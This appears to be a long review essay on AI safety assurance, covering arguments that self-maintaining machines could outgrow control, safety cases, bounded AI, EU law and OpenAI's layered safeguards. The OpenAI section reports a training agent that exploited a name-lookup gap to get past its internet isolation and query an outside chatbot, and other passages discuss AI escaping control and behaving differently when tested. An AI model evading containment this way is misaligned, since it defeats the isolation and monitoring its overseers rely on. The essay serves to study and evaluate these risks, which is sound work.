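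Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse. In it, companies that replace workers grow richer, use their wealth to influence politics, and then replace more workers. Real societies also have feedback that works the other way, because people who lose influence organise, strike, vote and sometimes revolt. He argues that people react to what they believe about a technology as well as to its effects, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. The expectation of very powerful AI might therefore set off a social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the AI exists.

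This is a good criticism of premise 3, though slightly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They answer "not necessarily", because companies that gain from replacing people could use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. That explains why opposition might fail but falls well short of showing that it would. Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong the opposition would be. He also expects conflict to open up other futures, but these are not very reassuring, since some involve sudden breaks.

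Pensioners give us another reason to doubt premise 3. They do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies compete hard for their votes. A society can evidently keep serving people whose labour it doesn't need. We don't know whether it would still do so if it needed hardly anybody's labour, because nobody has seen that happen.

### Machines that no longer need people

Forrest Landry, a philosopher, fears machines that could do without people. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, he starts by distinguishing narrow from general AI. A narrow AI works in one domain, such as answering medical questions or running a robot on a specific factory floor. A general AI works in many domains and can take on almost any task a person can. Landry sees real benefits in narrow AI but thinks those of general AI would be illusory in the long run. He also expects commercial and military competition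 to push people from narrow to general AI.

Remmelt Ellen, who has presented Landry's ideas to AI safety researchers for several years, uses a more demanding definition. *Limits to Control*, a glossary for this line of research, defines "fully autonomous AI" as an assembly of artificial components that keeps learning from its surroundings and maintains itself without humans or any other living thing. Landry was already willing to call GPT-4 general in 2023, when people still had to make its chips and supply its electricity, but his argument about extinction requires machines that can do these things themselves.

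Ellen and Landry call the argument substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the material something is made of. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets it out in nine steps, which come down to these:

1. No system, however intelligent, can predict and correct all the effects of its actions.
2. A self-maintaining system keeps changing, as it repairs parts, builds new ones and learns new code, and some of these changes have effects that it did not foresee.
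3. Changes that help components survive and multiply become more common, as in natural selection.
4. Preventing this would take more control than any system can have.
5. Machines need physical conditions that living things cannot survive.
6. Therefore, self-maintaining machines will eventually destroy all biological life, whatever goals they began with.

Nobody has to plan this outcome. AI researchers more often worry that an AI would deliberately seek power or resources because these help with almost any goal. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen contrasts that worry with selection from outside, which needs no goal. A component whose side effects happen to produce more components like it will become more common, just as a plant can spread without intending to. Ellen illustrates premise 5 with chip-making, which involves temperatures above 1,400°C, and computers, which run best in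 the cold. Landry estimates that the process would take less than 500 years.

If the argument is right, proofs about individual components would not help much, because every component might meet its specification while selection acted on effects the specifications left out.

### Is selection stronger than control?

Ellen and several readers agree that premise 4 is the crux, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose one machine module in a million has a quirk that makes it multiply 10% faster each year than the others. If nobody interferes, quirky modules will be as numerous as ordinary ones after about 145 years, because 1.1 to the power of 145 is about a million.

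Now suppose inspectors find and remove 20% of the quirky modules each year. The number of quirky modules relative to ordinary ones is then multiplied by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 each year, so the quirk dies out. If the inspectors find only 5%, the factor is 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045, and the quirky modules catch up in about 314 years. Removing roughly 9% a year would keep the ratio constant. A modest amount of control can therefore overcome constant selection, but under premise 4 no system could ever manage that amount.

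Ellen replies that inspection selects for whatever inspectors can't see. This does happen, as when antibiotics leave resistant bacteria to multiply. But the argument holds only if some variant is hard to detect, multiplies faster and harms living things, and every possible inspection system misses such a variant for long enough.

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argues that premise 4 is plausible but does not try to prove it. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas because errors about single molecules average out, but when three bodies orbit one another, a tiny error grows until the forecast is useless. If the world is more like the three bodies than the gas, even a superintelligence could not foresee the eventual effects of its actions.

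But controllers don't always need long forecasts. The guard on the water tank predicted only two seconds ahead. Some fighter aircraft are unstable by design, and fly safely because a computer corrects them many times a second. Frequent correction works for any effect that somebody measures in time. The argument is therefore strongest for effects that nobody thinks to measure, or that are irreversible by the time they show up.

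One critic of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* pointed out that engineers run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and use backups so that small errors cancel out instead of building up. A defender replied that a panel came off a Boeing 737 Max in flight, apparently through a series of small lapses, even though two fatal crashes of that model had already led to tighter controls. The example shows that control is never perfect, which hardly anyone disputes, but not that failures accumulate. Flying has become far safer over the decades because investigators learn from each accident. The defenders' better argument is that nobody could learn from a failure that caused extinction.

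A critic of *The convergent dynamic we missed* suggested that an AI could correct errors by keeping many copies of itself that constantly check each other's software and shut down any copy that has changed. With a 256-bit checksum, a short code computed from all of the software, a random change has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of going unnoticed. Ellen replies that this works for flipped bits but not for higher-level faults, such as a neural network's false beliefs or an unexpected interaction between automated factories. Ellen is right, because a checksum confirms only that a program has not changed, and these machines have to keep changing.

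The machines could instead install a new version only if it came with a proof of some property. This would protect people only if the property covered what they need from their surroundings. The engineers would then again have to write a world model of the biosphere.

The same critic added that an AI that really cared about people could notice the danger and shut itself down, or move most of its machinery to other planets. These remedies are speculative, but the argument is that extinction follows from *any* starting goals, so a single workable remedy would refute it. Ellen objects that the critic assumes the AI would stay well-disposed long enough to act. Readers who think an AI could stay well-disposed for even a few decades will find the critic more convincing.

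*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* summarises, for general readers, another of Landry's arguments for his conclusion. People and machines would need a barrier between their environments that stayed perfect for ever, and only the machines could maintain it. People would have no labour, ideas or anything else of value to the machines to offer in exchange, so the machines would have no reason to maintain it.

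A reader named Linda replied that this only restates the familiar alignment problem. She argued that an AI that cares about people would not need payment, so the question is whether anyone can build one, which the summary doesn't address. Landry answered that alignment ultimately depends on a shared metabolism, and that the aims of beings with different energy needs must diverge. He offers this as a general theory, but his answer assumes the connection between metabolism and aims that Linda was asking him to establish.

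Other critics find the reasoning impossible to check. One complained that Landry uses words like "proof" and "theorem" in non-standard senses and rests his case on a 517-page book of metaphysics. Ellen has since stopped calling it a proof and prefers "formal reasoning". He asks readers for patience because earlier impossibility results also took people a long time to accept. Some did, but mathematicians could check Gödel's theorems line by line.

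Ellen's group concedes much of this in *formalize the hashiness model of agi uncontainability*, a call for collaborators. It acknowledges that nobody has yet proved in mathematical notation, from sound premises, that such an AI is uncontrollable. The group planned to study, with the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, when a controller can keep the outputs of simple functions within bounds, using functions that differ in complexity and in how thoroughly they scramble information. The group left the step from "uncontrollable" to "extinction" for later work. HΩ's *Limits to Control Workshop* lists a paper on control limits by Sandberg and two colleagues as forthcoming. Landry also relies on Rice's theorem, which does not rule out proofs about particular systems.

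Even if premise 4 is true, it concerns machines that don't exist yet. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the evaluation group METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, disagree about when such machines might exist. Cotra thinks AI that can sustain and expand itself without people is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years and a 10 to 20% chance of never happening. He thinks robots will be expensive to maintain for a long time, and that much of what chip-makers know has never been written down. Cotra expects AI to learn that knowledge through training or experiment.

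For now, the argument identifies a possible danger but does not establish that it is unavoidable. The point that deserves the most attention, which also appears in arguments about gradual disempowerment, is that automation can remove a reason to protect people's health. For example, factory owners who need healthy workers have a reason not to poison them, but they lose that reason once the factory is fully automated.

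### Was bounded assurance meant to prevent this?

Supporters of bounded assurance can reply that they never promised to prevent such harms. A proof about a dam's water levels does not cover fish, so it is not refuted when the fish die. This is a fair defence of the modest version, but a weaker one of the most ambitious specification that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, which would cover everything humans might want in every context.

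Other technical methods would miss these harms too. Thorough testing would have shown that each AI in the benefits office calculated payments correctly. Making the AI do what its designers intended would not have helped either, because the designers intended to run the office with fewer clerks. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems is not enough. Leveson's approach to accidents would at least include the office's managers and their regulators in the analysis.

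A further defence is that institutions can deal with what proofs leave out. The Forest Service gave up its 10 a.m. rule in the 1970s, and foresters now light controlled fires to clear dead wood. A parliament could likewise require a benefits office to keep people in at least 30 of its 100 posts. This works where people can see the harm and have time to change course. It is much less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, because people are losing influence over the institutions that would have to act. In Landry's scenario, institutions would have to act before the machines became self-sufficient.

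Good assurance could even speed up the replacement of people by removing one practical reason for keeping them involved. An office that doubts its AI will keep clerks to check the results, whereas an office with a correct proof that the AI meets its specification may feel safe dismissing them.

### Who chooses the specification?

ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, has had to face this problem because its programme aims to make proofs about AI much easier to produce and more widely useful. The programme's director, Nora Ammann, is also one of Kulveit's co-authors. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, she hopes that verified AI will work in areas that now need human oversight at every step. She also asks whether institutions can absorb the technology "without losing the channels through which humans currently keep those institutions broadly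 aligned".

The plan also asks how the people affected by a specification can have a proper say in it. Every specification involves choices about how much risk is acceptable and whose interests matter more, and a proof can't make those choices. Suppose farmers want the dam's reservoir kept high for irrigation, while a town downstream wants it low in case of storms. Engineers could verify either of two limits, and the groups rate their gains as follows:

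| Group | High limit | Low limit |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 9 | 5 |
| Town | 1 | 4 |
| Sum | 10 | 9 |
| Product | 9 | 20 |

Adding up the gains favours the high limit. Multiplying them, a method that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining, favours the low one because it gives more weight to whoever gains least. If we also count anglers, who lose 3 under the high limit and gain 1 under the low, then addition favours the low limit too, by 10 to 7. The result depends on the method and on whose gains and losses are counted, and the proof would be equally valid whichever limit was chosen.

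Ammann wants research on how groups can deliberate about such choices, and on bargaining methods that still work when people's preferences are partly unknown. This is harder for AI that serves millions of people, many of whom will never hear that a specification exists.

A legitimate specification also needs institutions that act on it honestly. Ammann notes that a proof is useful only to the extent that parties are willing to act on it. A regulator who receives a proof from a company needs good reason to believe it applies to the system the company actually runs, but the company may not want to reveal its code. Cryptographers have methods for proving a statement without disclosing the information behind it, but Ammann thinks these methods need more work before they can handle proofs this large.

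She also asks what would keep the institutions open to audit and challenge once the technology is in use. In the Dutch benefits scandal, a proof that the software followed its rules would have given officials another reason to dismiss the families' complaints. ARIA's plan includes these questions and funding for research on them, but no answers yet.

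## How can partial proofs support a claim about a whole system?

A regulator deciding whether a hospital may let an AI give drugs wants to know whether patients will be safe, and a proof about one program is only part of the answer. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power combine such parts in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI and suggested that governments consider using them to check whether companies comply with future rules.

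A safety case starts from a top claim about the whole system. Engineers break it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. The evidence can be a proof, a test, years of operating records or an expert's judgement. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) add recorded doubts, which they call defeaters. A reviewer can attach a defeater to any part of the argument, and the engineers must either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay on file, so a later reviewer with the same doubt can find the answer.

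### A safety case for one drug

Suppose an AI decides how much morphine to give adults recovering from surgery on one ward. It sends each proposed dose to a guard. The guard passes the dose to a pump only if the patient's total for the past four hours, including the new dose, would be 10 milligrams or less. (The limit is invented for the example.) The top claim is that the system never seriously harms a patient by giving too much morphine.

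| Claim | Evidence | Can anyone prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The guard never orders a dose that takes the recorded four-hour total above 10 mg, whatever the AI proposes | Computer-checked proof about the guard's code | Yes |
| 2. The pump never delivers more than the guard orders | The maker's tests and the maintenance records | Only for the pump's software |
| 3. A total of 10 mg in four hours does not seriously harm any patient whom the staff connect | Clinical trials and doctors' judgement | No |
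| 4. The guard's record includes all earlier doses, and connected patients get morphine only from the pump | Ward procedures and audits | No |
| Top claim: it follows from claims 1 to 4 | Logic | Yes |

An early draft might well have left out claim 4. A nurse reviewing that draft could then record a doubt: some patients have already had morphine in the operating theatre. Such a patient could still get too much even if the first three claims were all true.

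Bloomfield and Rushby want every step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that the sub-claims together guarantee the claim above them. Trying to derive the top claim from the first three would have revealed the gap. So proof is useful both for the guard at the bottom and for the logic that joins the claims. People still have to judge whether claims 2, 3 and 4 are true.

That judgement often involves a step from what somebody measured to what ward staff need to know. The pump's maker may have measured 10,000 deliveries and found none too large. The useful claim is that a pump on the ward never delivers too much, which follows only if worn pumps on a busy ward behave like new ones in a laboratory. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for a stated theory to justify each such step. They also ask how much a piece of evidence adds to what people already believed, and whether it would fit the opposite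 claim just as well.

The case does not cover pain relief. A system that never gave any morphine would satisfy it, so the hospital needs a separate argument that patients get enough.

### The arithmetic of assumptions

Claims 2, 3 and 4 are the assumptions on which the proof depends. Let A mean that all three hold throughout a year, and let H mean that the system seriously harms somebody through an overdose that year. Then

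P(H) = P(H and A) + P(H and not A) ≤ P(H | A) + P(not A).

The chance of harm is at most the chance of harm when the assumptions hold, plus the chance that an assumption fails. The proof makes the first term zero. If each assumption fails on average once in a thousand years of operation, then

P(H) ≤ 0 + 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.003,

or three in a thousand per year. As with the estimate for the self-driving car, the sum is valid even if one event can make several assumptions fail together.

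Commercial aviation is much stricter, with a limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that regulators require such a failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the whole working life of all aircraft of one type, up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. The ward's bound of 0.003 per year, divided by 8,760 hours, is about 340 in a billion per hour. To match aviation, each of the three assumptions could fail only once in about 340,000 years, and no hospital has records that could show this.

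The comparison is a little unfair to the ward, because a plane crash can kill hundreds of people and an overdose harms one. Actual harm should also be lower than the bound, since many overdoses do no lasting damage. But the bound is for a single ward. If a thousand wards use the system, it allows for harm in about three of them each year, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks can become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale.

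The hospital could reduce the figure with another layer of protection, such as a monitor that calls a nurse when a patient's breathing slows. Suppose the monitor and nurse fail to prevent harm in one of every 100 cases where an assumption has failed. The bound falls to 0.003 × 0.01 = 0.00003 a year, or about 3.4 in a billion per hour, which is close to aviation's target. However, the one-in-100 rate has to hold when something else has already gone wrong. A staff shortage might lead to both an unrecorded dose and an unanswered alarm.

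The sum omits any assumption that nobody listed. If the nurse had not raised a doubt about the operating theatre, the hospital would have calculated a bound of 0.002, no matter how often patients arrived with morphine already in their blood.

### Adding tests and experience

For this reason a safety case should contain two judgements, according to Bloomfield and Rushby: how safe the system is, and how confident the reviewers are in that assessment. Suppose they are 95% confident that the case for the ward contains no mistake, such as a missing assumption. A mistaken case might mean any amount of harm, so the most that anyone can conclude about the first year is

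P(H) ≤ 0.003 + 0.05 = 0.053.

The doubt about the argument is now much larger than the risk described in it. Testing can change that doubt, but a better proof about the guard would hardly affect it.

Testing alone is very weak evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if a system runs for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. Showing a failure rate of one in a billion per hour would take about 115,000 years of testing, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once.

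It is much stronger evidence when people already have good reason to think that the system has no faults. Suppose the chance of this is 95%, and that a faulty system would get through n hours without a failure with probability x. After n hours without a failure, the chance of another 10n is

(0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x),

which is at least 96% whatever x is. A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have shown itself in the test, and a fault that causes very rare ones will probably stay hidden for a while longer.

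This means deployment can start small. Ten thousand hours of testing, which ten trial wards could complete in six weeks, would support about 100,000 hours of use, enough for eleven wards for a year. If that year passes without a failure, its 100,000 hours support a million more, enough for over a hundred wards for a year. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping.

The method has two conditions. First, the original 95% has to come from understanding how the system works, and people do not understand neural networks well enough to justify such a figure. On the ward, the figure can therefore apply to the guard and its surroundings but not to the AI. Second, the later hours have to resemble the earlier ones. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of medical imaging systems that learn from patients at a university hospital and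 then make more mistakes at a hospital that treats mainly veterans or people from rural areas. Similarly, a ward for patients with kidney disease would need new evidence for claim 3, because their bodies clear morphine's by-products more slowly.

Bootstrapping also means accepting a chance of up to 4% of a failure in the first year. This may be reasonable where staff would notice an overdose and could reverse it with an antidote, but not for a system whose first failure could kill thousands of people. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want reviewers to ask how much harm a wrong decision could do before anyone noticed it, and whether people could recover.

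### Relying on the AI as little as possible

Aviation meets its target because engineers understand nearly everything about how the critical parts of an aircraft behave. Bloomfield and Rushby think this level of understanding is infeasible for machine learning. They conclude that a safety case should depend on the AI as little as possible, and that simpler systems should guard the AI, as in the simplex architecture. They also want several layers of protection (defence in depth), so that no single failure can cause an accident.

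*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, a later position paper by Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), summarises this as engineering the "safe use of AI" instead of trying to make "safe AI". It calls the alignment of opaque systems intractable, which goes further than its argument requires. The paper shows why alignment is poor evidence in a safety case, because nobody can check it well, but not that alignment is impossible. A hospital would sensibly want an AI that proposes good doses as well as a guard that stops dangerous ones.

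Their approach works best where a simple program can do the checking. The guard on the ward needs only a clock and a list of doses. A guard for a self-driving car must locate the other cars, which usually requires machine learning. The National Academies describe a similar difficulty with operating domains. If a car may drive itself only in clear weather, something must detect fog, and a detector that uses machine learning will sometimes miss it.

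For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layers of guards. The outermost may use some AI, a simpler system guards it, and the last guard is an ordinary program engineers can verify. They also suggest guards built on different principles, which are less likely to make identical mistakes. This probably makes a system safer, but Bloomfield and Rushby admit nobody can say by how much, so it adds less to the confidence a safety case can justify.

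### How AI assurance can go wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby describe three ways AI assurance can fail. It may address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the right ones, or give the public and other users a false idea of what has been shown.

Their concern about the wrong risks comes from the history of aviation. They divide safety engineering into eight steps:

1. Describe the system's surroundings.
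2. State what the system should do.
3. Look for hazards, the circumstances that could lead to harm.
4. Write safety requirements.
5. Check that the requirements deal with all the hazards.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the specification and the finished system meet the requirements.
8. Put together the safety case.

They write that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure at step 7, although manufacturers use very little formal verification and rely mainly on reviews and tests. Investigators have traced all the failures to step 5, often together with earlier steps or wider failures in the organisation. Their example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, in which software called MCAS pushed the nose down because a sensor indicated that it was too high. The designers had not properly dealt with the possibility of this one sensor being wrong.

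By this count, formal verification strengthens the step that has caused the least trouble. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar point about guaranteed safe AI, which they otherwise treat as a welcome exception to weak practice. They say that its world model, specification and verifier cover only steps 1, 4 and 7, and that the hardest steps, 3, 5 and 8, are missing or at best implicit.

The aviation record agrees with Leveson's experience of software accidents and is a good reason to spend more effort on hazards. It is a weaker guide to the value of proof for AI. Reviews and tests are enough at step 7 because engineers can read and understand an autopilot's code. They cannot do this with a neural network, so without a guard, step 7 would probably start to cause accidents too.

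None of the company and national frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby examined mentioned guards or separate layers of protection. The companies mainly had testers attack the model and then adjusted it, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They also write that the failure rates tolerable in everyday products are many times higher than those tolerable in systems on which lives depend, and that engineers cannot close this gap just by applying everyday methods with more effort.

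Poor communication is fairly simple to fix. A safety case can run to thousands of pages, so the reviewers should write a short statement of why the system is safe and where and how people may use it. On the ward, the statement would include an instruction not to give morphine tablets to a connected patient, because claim 4 depends on nurses following it.

Safety cases have a weakness, because the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers in assurance, and recommend counter-cases arguing that the system is unsafe. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, find merit in a similar proposal, in which the developer gives regulators a safety case and a team of critics gives them a "risk case".

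### One purpose or many

A safety case is much easier to write for an AI with a specific purpose. A hospital's engineers, for example, know what their AI is for, so they can list the ways it might hurt a patient, estimate how serious each would be, and work out how much assurance they need. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast such systems with general assistants, which people use for programming, research, correspondence and almost anything else they do at a computer. Often nobody can specify a correct answer in advance, or check one except by judging it themselves. A correct answer may also cause harm if the user is planning an attack.

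The paper's advice on priorities has held up less well. It described artificial general intelligence as remote and urged policymakers to concentrate on systems only slightly more powerful than those of October 2025. AI has advanced a long way since then, which undermines the forecast. But this progress strengthens the engineering argument, because the faster AI advances, the less anyone can rely on a safety case written for last year's model.

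McDermid and colleagues study what happens when one company makes a general model and another builds a specific product with it. In their terms, the maker works "upstream", testing what the model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The builder works "downstream", assessing what could go wrong where the product is used. The same machine can pose very different risks in different places. A humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs limits on the force it can use. In a factory, the robot mainly endangers the workers who maintain it, so the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

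Upstream results are therefore hard to interpret. In some tests, attackers get past a model's safeguards in tens of per cent of attempts, while safety engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. McDermid and colleagues say that the attackers' success rate looks very far from acceptable, but that nobody can be sure without knowing how people will use the model.

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, lets a supplier develop a part without knowing its final use, as a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car and shows that the part is safe on those assumptions. The integrator, who builds the part into a particular car, must then confirm that each assumption is true of that car. If one is not, somebody has to change the part or the car. This is assume-guarantee reasoning,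 with tests and reviews in place of most of the proofs.

For example, the supplier of a motor controller might assume that the car cuts the power within 0.2 seconds of a fault signal. If the integrator's car takes 0.5 seconds, the supplier's evidence doesn't cover that car.

McDermid and colleagues have found the procedure difficult even for a motor. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars, which might be fitted at every wheel, at each front wheel with one more for the rear axle, or for the rear wheels only. The supplier had to analyse every arrangement, which was more work than analysing one actual car. A language model has far more possible uses, so its maker cannot write a complete list of assumptions for integrators to confirm.

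A more realistic aim is for the model's maker to report the general ways it tends to fail. McDermid and colleagues suggest that builders could then ask how each kind of failure would show up in their product. For example, if a model does worse in surroundings unlike its training data, the builder of a self-driving car can ask whether French and German road signs differ enough to matter. They also sketch a modular safety case, with separate arguments for the general model, the version adapted to one purpose, the whole system, and whether the system's benefits justify its risks. How to connect the first argument to the others is still a research problem.

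### Purpose and systemic risk in EU law

The European Union's AI Act divides the subject similarly. For many systems, the legal duties depend on the intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies, including its context and conditions. An AI that sets morphine doses would normally count as high-risk, because it is a medical device or a safety component of one. Its provider would have to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep records and make human oversight possible.

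A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the Act classifies it by its capabilities and reach instead. The most capable models count as general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, although the provider can contest it. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI's *frontier governance framework* covers these models mainly after release, but in some cases also while only the company's staff use them.

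The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The high-risk rules have a later timetable, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them further.

The two kinds of assessment measure different things. An evaluation of systemic risk might show that a model gives little help to terrorists, but it would not measure how often the model misreads a patient's weight. The Act partly deals with this by moving the responsibility. A hospital that adapted a general chatbot to set drug doses could become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that brings. It is less clear whether the hospital could get enough information from the chatbot's maker to carry out those duties.

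### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI is trying to write safety cases for general models while it trains them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability adds complexity.

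In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the layers of safeguards the company uses from training to release. A model and its safeguards must now pass one review before the model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the model, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

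The safeguards resemble the defence in depth that Bloomfield and Rushby had found missing. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating models from the internet and monitoring them, because it does not think alignment alone can prevent harm. An incident on 20 September showed why one layer is not enough. An agent in training was supposed to have no internet access, but it found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Stopping the work then took two and a half hours. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has since added blocks in two independent layers, and that a central control can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

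In safety-case terms, the claim that the agent could not reach the internet was false, but a separate layer limited the consequences. Once staff start using a model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so OpenAI depends less on isolation and more on the model's alignment, together with filters and monitoring. Bloomfield and Rushby trust this kind of evidence least, but a safety case would need it most when the model can do the most damage.

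## Could AI development be limited to bounded systems?

Safety cases are easier to write for single-purpose AI than for general-purpose AI. Some researchers conclude that companies should, at least for now, stop building general-purpose AI and build only systems whose effects can be limited in advance. Under such a policy, bounded assurance might be enough, because nobody would run a system that needed more.

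### From Tool AI to Bounded AI

The idea is older than today's language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, disagreed with researchers who expected any advanced AI to act on its own in pursuit of a goal. He thought advanced AI was more likely to resemble Google Maps, which works out a route and leaves the driving to a person. He called this Tool AI, a system that answers questions and recommends actions but has no large effect on the world unless a person knowingly acts on the answer.

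Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a larger version of this idea in 2019. He argued that many specialised AI services, each with a limited task, could together do what people wanted from a superintelligence. No single service would need broad, long-term goals.

Critics of Tool AI replied that it would not stay a tool. An AI pursuing a goal has a reason to act instead of advising, because acting often works better. Its users also have a reason to let it act, since carrying out its recommendations by hand is slow.

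Bounded AI, a proposal from 2025, gives some ground to these critics by letting the AI act, but only within one domain. Its effects must stay within known limits, and people must be able to interrupt them before they become serious. Both requirements apply inside the domain and outside it. For an AI that runs experiments in a robotic laboratory, they might look like this:

| | Inside the laboratory | Outside the laboratory |
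|---|---|---|
| Bounded | The AI can use only 200 approved chemicals | The AI has no network connection and can send out only test results |
| Interruptible | Staff can stop any experiment before its next step | Staff can hold back results before anyone acts on them |

The proposal's supporters want the limits outside the domain to be stronger, because people usually have less control over what happens there.

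The case for limiting AI development to bounded systems depends on a conjecture that some range of capabilities can deliver the main benefits of superintelligence without being enough for a catastrophe. Suppose only two capabilities matter, biology and persuasion, each scored from 0 to 10. A system is very useful if it scores 8 or more on either, and potentially catastrophic if its two scores add up to more than 12. A system with 9 in biology and 2 in persuasion is then both useful and safe. But if a score of 7 in biology alone were enough for a catastrophe, no useful biology system would be safe.

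The supporters of bounded systems call a domain "high-risk" if the useful abilities are hard to separate from the dangerous ones, and they concede that such domains are common. Their examples include self-driving cars, medical research and psychotherapy. They also rule out handing AI safety research to AI, apart from subtasks that people can check, because nobody understands the field well enough to set the limits.

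Supporters pointed to the uneven abilities of AI. In early 2025, one leading model could answer doctoral-level science questions but could not play perfect noughts and crosses. Such evidence dates quickly, because a weakness that nobody designed may disappear in the next model. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a better example because it is narrow by design. Supporters suggest designing other systems the same way, for instance by leaving politics and society out of the training data for an AI that develops drugs.

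### Putting the limits into law

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car is fairly autonomous but can only drive, and a chatbot can discuss almost any subject but waits for instructions. Aguirre argues that an AI with all three properties at or above the level of the best humans could replace people entirely, and that nobody could control a much more capable one. He wants governments to prevent such systems while companies keep building powerful tools, which may combine any two of the properties.

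He proposes four measures:

- Companies would have to measure and report the computation they use to train and run AI.
- Governments would cap that computation, partly through security features in the chips.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had been careful.
- The most capable systems would need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone developed them, while weaker or more specialised ones would face lighter rules.

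The caps are enforceable in principle because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. But the caps would need regular revision. If the computation needed for a given result halved every year, then after three years a fixed cap would allow results that originally took eight times as much computation.

Liability works through incentives. Suppose a general agent would earn its maker £100 million a year more than a narrow tool, but has a 1% chance each year of doing £20 billion of damage. Strict liability adds an expected cost of £200 million a year, which makes the narrow tool more profitable. But a company worth only £5 billion can't pay more than £5 billion in damages, so its expected cost is £50 million a year and the general agent is more profitable again. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to what insurers could pay, and the harms that worry Aguirre most exceed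 that amount.

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed a simpler rule. He would make AGI illegal unless it came with provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without figures for its side effects.

The comparison is useful partly because it is imperfect. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the maker can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This inference works because later patients resemble those in the trial and a drug can't behave differently when it is being tested. A capable AI might behave differently during tests, so the same figure would be much weaker evidence of its safety. A bound from a proof would avoid that problem, but it would be only as good as the world model behind it, so the regulator would have to assess the model as well as the bound.

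### A loop around the tool

Hatfield-Dodds thinks Tool AI is both uncompetitive and unstable. It is uncompetitive because ordinary software, however well verified, won't match machine learning at the things machine learning does best. It is unstable because anyone can turn a tool into an agent with a short program:

1. Ask the tool which action would best advance the goal, written as a command for a robot.
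2. Carry out the command.
3. Tell the tool what happened, and go back to step 1.

The way people use AI in late 2026 largely supports him. Companies sell general models as agents, and Ammann writes that such agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. Customers chose these agents freely, and evidently prefer an AI that completes the task.

The loop defeats any limit that depends on the AI only giving advice, but not a guard at step 2, which is why Bounded AI and guaranteed safe AI both allow agents. But someone who runs the loop on their own computer can leave out the guard. Aguirre answers that the market's preference reflects the present rules, and that caps and liability would change which products are profitable. That may be true, but no government has tried such measures on this scale.

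### Combined tools and dangerous tools

Limits on single systems also fail if people can combine the systems. In the example above, a system that scores 9 in biology and 2 in persuasion is safe, and so is one that scores 2 in biology and 9 in persuasion. A program that passes work between them scores 9 in both. Spera's theorem about AI agents describes the same failure. Supporters of Bounded AI accept that the limits must apply to the whole assembly, which can do more than the model inside it if it has extra tools, or less if a monitor restricts it. Someone must then track who connects which systems and tools.

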